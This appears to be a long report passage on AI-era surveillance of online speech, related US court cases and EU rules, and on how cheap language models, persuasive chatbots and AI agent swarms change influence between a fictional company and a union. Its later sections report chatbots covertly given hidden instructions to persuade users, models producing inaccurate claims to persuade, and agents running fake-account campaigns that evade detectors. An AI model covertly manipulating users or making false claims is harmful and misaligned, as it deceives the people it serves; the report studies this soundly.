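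Punishing critics can also make other people bolder. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017. Prominent Saudis criticised the government less after it imprisoned them, but their Twitter followers criticised it more. Those followers may have been braver than most Saudis, and the study couldn't measure how many people never dared to post.

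All three studies concern governments. Company monitoring may have less effect on speech while it stays secret, because people who don't know about it have no reason to censor themselves in response.

### What the unions allege

In October 2025 three American unions, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helps represent them. Its *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the two departments use AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes, and that officials then threaten, detain or deport people for those views. According to the complaint, the targeted posts include those that express "hostile attitudes" toward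 the United States or what the government regards as antisemitism, and those that make light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

Some of the monitoring that the unions allege is on the public record. US Citizenship and Immigration Services reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. In June 2025 the State Department said it would instruct applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and in December it extended social media vetting to skilled workers on H-1B visas. The unions still have to prove that these measures form a single programme that selects people by viewpoint.

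The role of AI is also uncertain. When the unions sued, The Intercept (2025) reported that the exact tools were "shrouded in mystery". Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a contract for Zignal's software, but a contract doesn't show whom the agency looked up. The government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026) says that surveillance software had not identified any of the three permanent residents whose cases the complaint describes.

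Testimony in a related case suggests that officials may not have needed such software. In July 2025 a Homeland Security official said that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website where an anonymous private group had already profiled critics of Israel. The judge ruled in September 2025 that the government's targeting of noncitizens at universities violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

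### What the members said

The unions asked their members whether the alleged programme had changed their behaviour. The government's memorandum gives the numbers from the complaint.

| Union | Replies | Already knew of the alleged programme | Of those, changed their social media activity | Noncitizens who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | Over 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
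| CWA | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

Members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration, and many also avoided criticising Israel or supporting Palestinians. Some stopped attending rallies. According to EFF, one member decided not to report wage theft.

The survey can show that such people exist and what reasons they give, but not how common they are, because members chose whether to answer. The UAW has nearly a million active and retired members and the AFT has 1.8 million, so those who replied are a tiny minority. Suppose a union surveys 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have changed their posts. If 20% of those 1,000 reply but only 3% of the others do, the union gets 200 replies from people who changed their posts and 270 from people who didn't. It would report that 43% had changed their posts, when the true figure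 is 10%.

People can also be wrong about why they changed their behavior. A student who stopped posting in March 2025 may have been reacting to televised arrests of protesters, not to software. With members' consent, researchers could measure the change directly by comparing their posts before and after each announcement, using citizens in the same workplaces as a comparison group.

Even citizens would be an imperfect comparison group, because many of them changed their behaviour too. About half of the UAW's citizen respondents who knew of the alleged programme said they had done so. The government argues that they must have misunderstood the programme, since it isn't aimed at citizens, but many were more likely worried about other people. Of the 332 AFT members who changed their activity, 270 said they feared scrutiny of themselves or of relatives, colleagues and other associates. A few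 members of two of the unions said they became more active in response, much as the Saudi followers did.

### Why surveillance is hard to challenge in court

A US federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. Someone arrested for a post can easily show this, but someone who only suspects that an agency is reading their posts usually can't, because the agency keeps its targets secret.

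Two Supreme Court decisions make it especially difficult to sue the government over monitoring that chills speech. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists objected to the Army's collection of information on civilian protests, and the court held that a "subjective" chill was not enough to give them standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad, and some had paid to travel so they could talk in person. The court ruled that they couldn't prove interception was "certainly impending", and that spending money to avoid a speculative harm didn't give them standing.

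The government used this reasoning against the unions. It argued that percentages from a survey can't show that any particular member faces a real threat. The complaint also describes 23 anonymous members, but the government said 21 of them had no pending application for a visa or other immigration benefit. The other two did, but the complaint didn't identify anyone the agency had refused because of its social media checks. The government also argued that the unions' expertise was in workplaces, not immigrants' speech, and that immigration law requires challenges to deportation to go through the immigration courts.

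The unions replied that their members had already suffered harm. Their brief (EFF, 2026) listed four injuries: viewpoint discrimination, coercive threats, demands to disclose social media accounts and open them to the public, and the loss of speech that other members had a right to hear. Demands for account access are easier to prove than secret monitoring because the recipient knows about them.

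On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's motion to dismiss the case. He found standing on two grounds, harm to the unions themselves and harm to their members (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). The ruling, which EFF (2026) called a "victory", lets the case go forward, but the judge hasn't decided whether the programme exists as the unions describe it or whether it is illegal. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the unions may learn which tools the agencies use and whether anyone tested their accuracy.

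### When fighting disinformation is the alleged censorship

Other plaintiffs have accused the government of suppressing speech through its work against disinformation. Much of that criticism concerned the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office for countering foreign propaganda that closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it. A year earlier, the state of Texas and two conservative outlets, the Daily Wire and the Federalist, had sued the department, alleging that it funded and promoted tools that pushed advertisers and platforms away from American media.

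Two of the organisations at issue, NewsGuard and GDI, rated the reliability of news sites. The centre had supported NewsGuard with $25,000 and GDI with $100,000. These were small sums, and an advertiser could avoid the Federalist for many reasons. But the plaintiffs' objection doesn't depend only on the amount, because a government that may not punish a newspaper for its opinions shouldn't be able to pay a contractor to do it.

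The judge refused to dismiss the case and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from the government. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced a settlement, saying that it "ensures the unlawful practices at issue will not recur". The announcement doesn't list the terms, such as any payment or any rule for future grants. Docket Alarm's *DOJ Settles Social Media Censorship Suit Over Biden-Era State Department Program* notes that the settlement avoided a ruling on the merits, so no court weighed the evidence. The government's description of the practices as unlawful is weak evidence that they were, because by then it agreed politically with the plaintiffs and had little reason to defend the previous administration.

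In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because they hadn't linked particular officials to particular removals closely enough. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided the same year, it held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade private companies, but may not coerce them into punishing it. When a post disappears, users can rarely tell whether officials persuaded or coerced the platform.

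### The policy against content moderation researchers

The State Department then began to treat work against disinformation as grounds for keeping people out of the country. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign nationals involved in "censorship" of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the department expanded the policy that December by instructing consular officers in a cable to search H-1B applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, compliance and online safety work, and to seek grounds for refusing them visas.

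Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about penalties under EU law. The other four worked for private groups and included Clare Melford of GDI and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed was already living in the country as a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable.

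The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it punished research and advocacy for their viewpoint.

The coalition's evidence of a chill was stronger than a survey. Several members had asked it to remove their names from its website, and noncitizen members had declined to put theirs on its research report. The coalition had suspended events in the United States and spent tens of thousands of dollars splitting its annual summit between two countries so that members wouldn't have to cross a border. The government cited *Clapper* to argue that the fear was subjective. Boasberg disagreed, because the State Department had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and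 had said it "stands ready and willing to expand" the list. He accepted the summit costs because the coalition had spent the money to keep its existing work going, not to campaign against the policy.

Boasberg didn't rule on Ahmed's deportation or anyone's visa. He also left open how the government may respond when a foreign official uses state power to suppress speech in America, which is a fair concern. A European regulator can fine a platform, while a researcher can only publish a report and urge others to act on it. According to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a Knight Institute page by the coalition's lawyers, the judge has since partly granted a request to clarify his order and asked for further arguments.

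GDI's ratings were at issue in both the Texas case and this one, but the legal questions differ. Even if the government was wrong to fund the ratings, GDI would still have the right to publish them.

### Public posts are still personal data in Europe

The EU's GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person and has no general exemption for public posts. If Tarrow kept a file on a former worker in France, the GDPR would apply even if every line came from a public profile.

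Tarrow would need a legal basis for the file, probably its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the worker's. It would normally have to tell the worker about the file within a month, which Monsanto had failed to do with the people on its lists. The worker could ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and object to the file.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for data on politics, religion, health, sexual orientation and union membership, and these would apply to the file on Tarrow's union organiser. One exception covers sensitive facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EU's top court read this exception narrowly in October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the court ruled that this did not allow Meta to use other data about it to target advertisements at him.

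A company that monitors 10,000 accounts would struggle to notify every author. The GDPR lets it skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, provided it protects people in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice. This is reasonable for counting posts about a product, but few authors will find a notice on the website of a monitoring company they have never heard of. Enforcement across borders is also difficult. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview said EU law didn't apply to it.

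### What the Digital Services Act and the AI Act add

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying risks to society in the EU. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A monitoring company doesn't qualify, but it can buy a data feed under contract. A researcher who wants to check the company's bot count may therefore wait months for data that the company receives in real time.

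Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. Fake investment advice that costs people their savings could meet this test, but a few hundred fake customers praising Tarrow's soup probably wouldn't.

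The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Developers must also build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content, although systems already on sale got a few extra months to comply. AI-written text meant to inform the public about a matter of public interest needs a visible label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tarrow could therefore publish a chatbot's statement about the fire doors without a label once a press officer had checked it, though a label wouldn't have told readers who paid for the statement.

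The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027.

### Viginum's published limits

France has written limits on monitoring into the rules for Viginum, its agency for detecting foreign interference online. A July 2021 decree sets four conditions for such interference. A foreign state or group must be involved, directly or indirectly. The campaign must deliberately spread claims on a large scale by artificial or automated means. The claims must be plainly inaccurate or misleading, and must threaten France's fundamental interests.

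A second decree, from December 2021, lets Viginum collect public posts automatically but forbids it to use facial recognition or voice identification. An ethics committee oversees the work and publishes reports. Viginum also publishes some of its evidence. In February 2024 it exposed the network of pro-Russian sites now known as Pravda, and other researchers could examine the sites.

The third condition is hard to reconcile with the deputy head's statement that Viginum doesn't decide whether claims are true, since someone has to judge that a claim is plainly misleading. Publishing the limits doesn't prove that staff obey them, but it does allow a French critic who appears in a Viginum file to compare the file with the decree. Critics of the British disinformation unit learned of its internal rules only after a campaign group obtained them.

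### Comparing the rules

| What the rules control | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Few federal limits on collecting public posts | Collectors need a legal basis and must usually give notice |
| Profiling | The Privacy Act restricts federal records of citizens' and permanent residents' protected speech | People can see their files and object; sensitive data gets more protection |
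| Pressure on platforms | Officials may persuade but not coerce | Platforms must give users reasons for removing posts and a way to appeal |
| Hidden sponsorship | Agents of foreign governments generally have to register; fake customer reviews are illegal | Political advertisements must name their sponsor; companies may not pose as consumers |

The Privacy Act dates from 1974 and has a large exception for law enforcement. It also doesn't protect people on temporary visas, who make up most of the UAW's noncitizen respondents.

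Private clients face much weaker limits in the United States because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Tarrow can monitor the boycott, rank its critics and ask a platform to remove their posts without raising a constitutional question. Even California's privacy law, one of the country's strongest, excludes most information people have made public themselves. Labour law bars employers from spying on workers' union activity, but it wouldn't protect a customer, a reporter or a scientist.

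European law covers private clients, but enforcement depends heavily on someone discovering the file. The French regulator fined Monsanto two years after journalists revealed its lists. Neither system generally requires monitoring companies to publish their error rates or to tell people that software has labelled them as bots. Enforcing rules on hidden sponsorship also depends on discovery, because an agency that runs fake accounts won't disclose its client's name.

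A private client can also pass its findings to a government. Canary Mission needed no warrant to profile students, and Homeland Security could then use the names. A court can review how officials used such a list, but in the United States a student may have no right to see it before officials act on it.

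## How more capable AI models change who has influence

Tarrow Foods, the invented soup maker, used to have a large advantage over the union branch that supports the boycott, because it could pay an agency to read thousands of posts and write hundreds. Either side can now use language models to do both cheaply. Whether this makes the two sides more equal depends on the cost of reaching people, how persuasive the messages are, whether anyone catches the fake ones, and who has the data and the audience.

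### What a post costs

Suppose an agency pays a writer $10 an hour to produce five posts, or $2 per post. If a language model writes the drafts, and the same person checks 50 an hour and finds 75% usable, the agency gets 37.5 posts an hour at about $0.27 each, before computing costs. With these illustrative figures, $1,000 buys 3,750 posts instead of 500.

When an agency publishes 7.5 times as many fake posts about a boycott, readers don't have 7.5 times as much time to read them. Suppose people following the boycott have time for a million post views a day, spread evenly over 10,000 genuine posts. Adding 500 fake posts would get the agency about 48,000 of those views, and adding 3,750 would get it 273,000. If the other side also added 3,750, the agency's views would fall to 214,000. These figures overstate the agency's reach, because platforms don't spread views evenly and a new account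 has almost no followers.

The account that posts a message usually matters more than the text. In the Rybar case, a tweet posted by a large account got more than 150,000 views, while another posted by a small account got 57. At the prices above, a handwritten tweet from the large account would cost about 1/350 as much per view as a machine-drafted one from the small account, though someone first had to build the large account's following. Advertising can also supply an audience. OpenAI thought targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded to a romance scam that used AI-generated material.

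In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured what it costs to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for the AI, so a free model would have saved little more than 1%. Offering people a dollar to take part cut the cost per conversation to $2.64, but fewer than 1% of the 8,253 users who saw that offer wrote at least two messages.

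A chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, according to one estimate, compared with $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. This ranking depends on the assumption that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in an experiment, while chatbots work just as well in both. The median expert consulted for the estimate put the figure for advertisements at 14%, which would cut their cost to about $7 a voter and make them much cheaper than chatbots.

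### How well chatbots persuade people who agree to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people about 9 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

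Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than later training. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size, different later training, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade a participant most, and sent only that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point. Detailed files like GoLaxy's may therefore do little to improve an argument, although they still help an operator decide whom to approach.

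Instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best. They made models 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade, and were more effective than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. But they also reduced accuracy. Under these instructions, fact-checking rated 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims were probably a side effect, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

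Voters' opinions of candidates can be harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Stopping the chatbots from using facts reduced their effect by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

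In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the least.

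AI models are now also more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, researched their issues in advance and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points further than members of the public did.

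The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants also struggled to tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

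| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | About 9 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US and about 10 elsewhere, among opposing voters | About a third after some weeks |
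| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5,198 Americans, one immigration policy | About 13 points more support | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people | 12.9 points among those surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy and the others measured movement along a scale. But in every experiment, most of the effect had disappeared by the last follow-up. A campaign could hold its conversations in the week before a vote, while a company that wants customers to return for years would have to keep talking to them.

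A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Tarrow can't assume that a chatbot that improves shoppers' opinion of the company will also increase soup sales.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

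Participants in most of these studies were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In Lin's experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Someone scrolling through a social media feed can skip a post after three words. Posts are also short, which removes much of the advantage AI gains from writing quickly and at length.

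Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They recruited American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about the policy.

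Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the effects would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden arguments seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The lack of openings doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose usual questions gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet changed their minds no more. The hidden arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

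Users in the group with the hidden instructions were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. That could further weaken a campaign, because people find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is politically biased, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

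This is the best evidence so far on how much an AI company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. It tested only one little-discussed issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot, and a company could also train its model to persuade. The effect on votes is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. If the estimate of 1 point is right, a chatbot with 10 million voters among its users could still shift 100,000 of their votes.

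### Swarms of AI agents

A covert campaign can succeed by making a view look popular, even if it never wins an argument. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of AI agents could do this far better than older bots. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, work on several platforms and need little human supervision. The journal *Science* published the article in January 2026.

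People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. That can be sensible if the others made up their minds separately. Suppose a shopper reads 25 comments about how a company treats its workers, and one operator's AI agents wrote 20 of them. She thinks she has heard from 25 people, when 20 of the comments came from a single source. If she repeats the majority view to her friends, any she persuades will be real supporters of the operator's position.

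Schroeder and colleagues expect such agents to test thousands of messages, keep the ones that get a response and stay in a community for months. Agents could also harass a critic with abuse that looks spontaneous. Exposure might even help the operator, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to dismiss real ones as bots.

AI models can already do some of the work of running influence campaigns. The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 let a model decide how its fake accounts responded to posts. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns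 without direct human control.

There is less evidence that a swarm would change opinions. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated agents quickly shifted beliefs in the direction their operators wanted, but only in simulations, and simulated people can differ greatly from real ones. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it studied real people. Agents with no special role in a group changed which shared convention its members settled on, through many small adjustments. But a convention is easier to change than a political opinion, since people usually benefit from following the same convention as everyone else. The experiment also left out the separate communities and opinion leaders of a real social network.

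A study of Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 found no measurable effect on Americans' views. Schroeder and colleagues accept this finding but attribute it to the limits of campaigns run by people, which they say AI could overcome. AI would certainly remove the limit on how much campaigns can write, but it's less clear that it would help them reach people who don't already agree. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to decide elections in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

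The field experiment with the hidden chatbot tested one voice making an argument, not many that seemed to agree, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A better test would show people a discussion, randomly vary how many of the participants are AI agents, and measure both what people think and what they believe most others think. If only their beliefs about others changed, a swarm of agents could still discourage people from speaking without persuading them.

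### Agents with real people behind them

Consumer AI agents can now browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their owners connect. This allows a kind of campaign that software for finding fake accounts isn't designed to catch.

Suppose 400 people who support the boycott each tell an AI agent to ask their local supermarket to stop stocking Tarrow soup. The agents find the right managers and write 400 different emails, each sent from the supporter's own address and mentioning the shop where that person buys groceries. The emails are automated, but nobody is posing as someone else. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that personal AI tools could help people who lack the time or don't write the language well to take part in public life, provided the tools disclose that they are AI.

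Suppose Tarrow offers free soup to customers who connect their accounts to an app, and the app writes to the same managers in the customers' names. The customers are real and have technically agreed, but some may never have thought about the fire doors. This is close to astroturfing, but to the managers it would look much like the boycott supporters' campaign.

The two campaigns differ in how much the owner knew and chose, which analyzing the emails cannot show. A supermarket could ask a random 40 of the senders what they want. Telephoning would be better than replying by email, because agents would probably answer some of the emails.

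Agents also make the number of letters a politician receives a weaker measure of how strongly people feel. An office that received 400 handwritten letters could assume that 400 people had each spent part of an evening writing. It could infer much less if each letter took ten seconds to write, yet reading them would take as long as before. At three minutes each, 5,000 emails would take a member of staff 250 hours. The office would probably use a language model to summarise them, and the politician would then see one agent's summary of what thousands of other agents had written.

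People with few connections may gain influence at first, because with AI a competent letter no longer takes education or spare time. But if offices respond by giving less weight to letters from strangers, people who can get a meeting will have more influence.

### Catching fakes and making new ones

Even imperfect detection of fake accounts can make a campaign expensive. Suppose a convincing fake account costs $5 to set up and each post costs $0.27 to write. If the account lasts for 100 posts, the total cost is $0.32 per post. If the platform removes it after ten, the cost rises to $0.77 per post. Better language models make posts cheaper to write, but they reduce the cost of replacing accounts only if they also make the accounts harder to detect.

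AI agents can already vary their wording, which defeats software that looks for copied text. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to also train agents to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. Stricter detectors would then wrongly flag more real people, because honest users can also behave alike without anyone organising them. The researchers therefore recommend making manipulation more expensive and riskier, and don't expect to stop it completely.

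They also propose ways to prove that a real person runs an account without revealing who it is. This would help against invented people, but many people online have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may not trust any system that has checked their identity. It also wouldn't distinguish Tarrow's soup offer from the boycott supporters, because everyone in both campaigns is a real person.

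Defenders can use the same models as the operators. An investigator checking 10,000 accounts might have a model read the last 100 posts from each. At the rates in the stance-labelling tests, reading those million posts would cost about $1,300 with GPT-5.6 or $70 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but buying them from X at its standard price would cost $5,000. X already has the posts, along with login records that it doesn't sell, so it has a lasting advantage over any outside investigator.

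If detection gets much worse, famous people and large companies could benefit. Schroeder and colleagues warn that when feeds fill with AI-written posts, platforms and readers may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. A worker who posts a true story from a new account would then be easier to ignore than before AI made fake workers easy to create.

### Who gains?

Small groups gain most from cheaper analysis. Tarrow paid an agency to sort 40,000 posts into narratives. If all the posts were on X, the union branch could buy them for $200 and have a model label them for $3 to $52. It could also check rumours before repeating them, translate what workers are saying in other languages, and draft a reply the same evening. A few years ago it would have needed an agency or a lot of volunteers to do this.

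The next level of data is much harder to get, because X negotiates a contract with each buyer of its full stream. Large monitoring companies also have archives going back years. With a free model, the union branch can follow one dispute well, but without this data it can't easily check whether this week's anger at Tarrow is unusual for the food industry.

Distribution is just as unequal. Tarrow can print its answer on every can, advertise to everyone who searched for the boycott, and ask supermarkets to display a notice. The union has members who know the workers and are trusted by their neighbours. That may count for more in the town around the factory, but it won't help the union reach shoppers 300 miles away. Tarrow also has lawyers. A language model can help a small website answer a legal threat, but the website would still have to pay for a trial. The Mexican reporter who took down his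 article after a false copyright claim had a good case but couldn't afford to argue it.

Small groups can also get persuasive models, but only to a limited extent. Llama 3.1 8B is small and free, but the model that chose its replies was trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions researchers had measured. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 for each conversation they bought through a survey company. At that price, the training data would cost roughly $135,000, which a government could easily afford but a union branch could not. If someone published a model that chose replies this well, governments would lose that advantage.

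Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to models, the companies that build them would still have a great deal of power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a chatbot writes Tarrow's press releases but refuses to draft the union's appeal for a boycott. Tarrow would have an advantage that neither side had paid for, and the union might not know about it. Outsiders can look for such differences by giving a model matching requests from opposite sides, since a bias has to appear in the answers to have any effect. An obvious change can quickly become public, as in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

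AI companies can also see some covert campaigns that nobody else can. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". But OpenAI notes that operators may use several AI models at different stages of their work. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead even though ChatGPT had refused to help plan it.

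Companies are much less likely to notice misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't read the requests or close the account. This was true of most of the models that the Chinese police teams used. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, but a campaign doesn't need the strongest model to write ten-word comments. Published threat reports will therefore miss many careful operators and overrepresent careless ones.

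Open-weight models also protect people with good reasons for privacy. Workers preparing a complaint against a large employer may not want their plans stored by a company that sells software to that employer. Restricting these models would make some campaigns easier to find but would leave every small group dependent on the same few companies.

Present evidence suggests that AI helps small groups most with work they do openly, such as understanding a dispute and writing clearly about it. Large clients gain less from cheaper writing because they could already pay for it, but they can combine it with data and audiences that small groups lack. Covert operators can produce posts more cheaply, but so far those posts have seldom reached many readers.

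### What would show the balance moving?

The number of AI-written posts will almost certainly rise, and it says little about influence. The measurements below would be more useful.

| What to measure | Sign of a shift toward small groups | Sign of a shift toward large or covert clients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching 1,000 real people | It falls for groups with no advertising budget | It falls only for clients who already have large audiences |
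| Change in opinion during ordinary use | Public models persuade as well as privately trained ones | Hidden or privately trained persuasion has much larger effects than it does now |
| Survival of fake accounts | Platforms remove them sooner without flagging more real people | They last longer, or platforms flag more real people to catch them |
| Access to posts | Outside researchers can retrieve most of what users see | More data is available only under private contracts |
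| Share of views | More goes to accounts with few followers and real owners | More goes to the largest accounts |

Measuring small changes in opinion will take large studies. Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people, but a study with the same design would need about 37,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in votes. AI companies could easily run a study that large, but outsiders would have good reason to want independent researchers to control the design and be free to publish the result.

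Measuring how long fake accounts survive would be cheaper. A platform could let outside researchers create 300 harmless fake accounts, some run by people and some by AI agents, without telling the staff who look for fakes. The accounts could discuss an invented brand of soup. The researchers would record how many days each account lasted and how many real people had followed it by then. They would also need to count the real accounts the platform removed by mistake during the same weeks, since a platform could catch all 300 fakes by banning far too many accounts.
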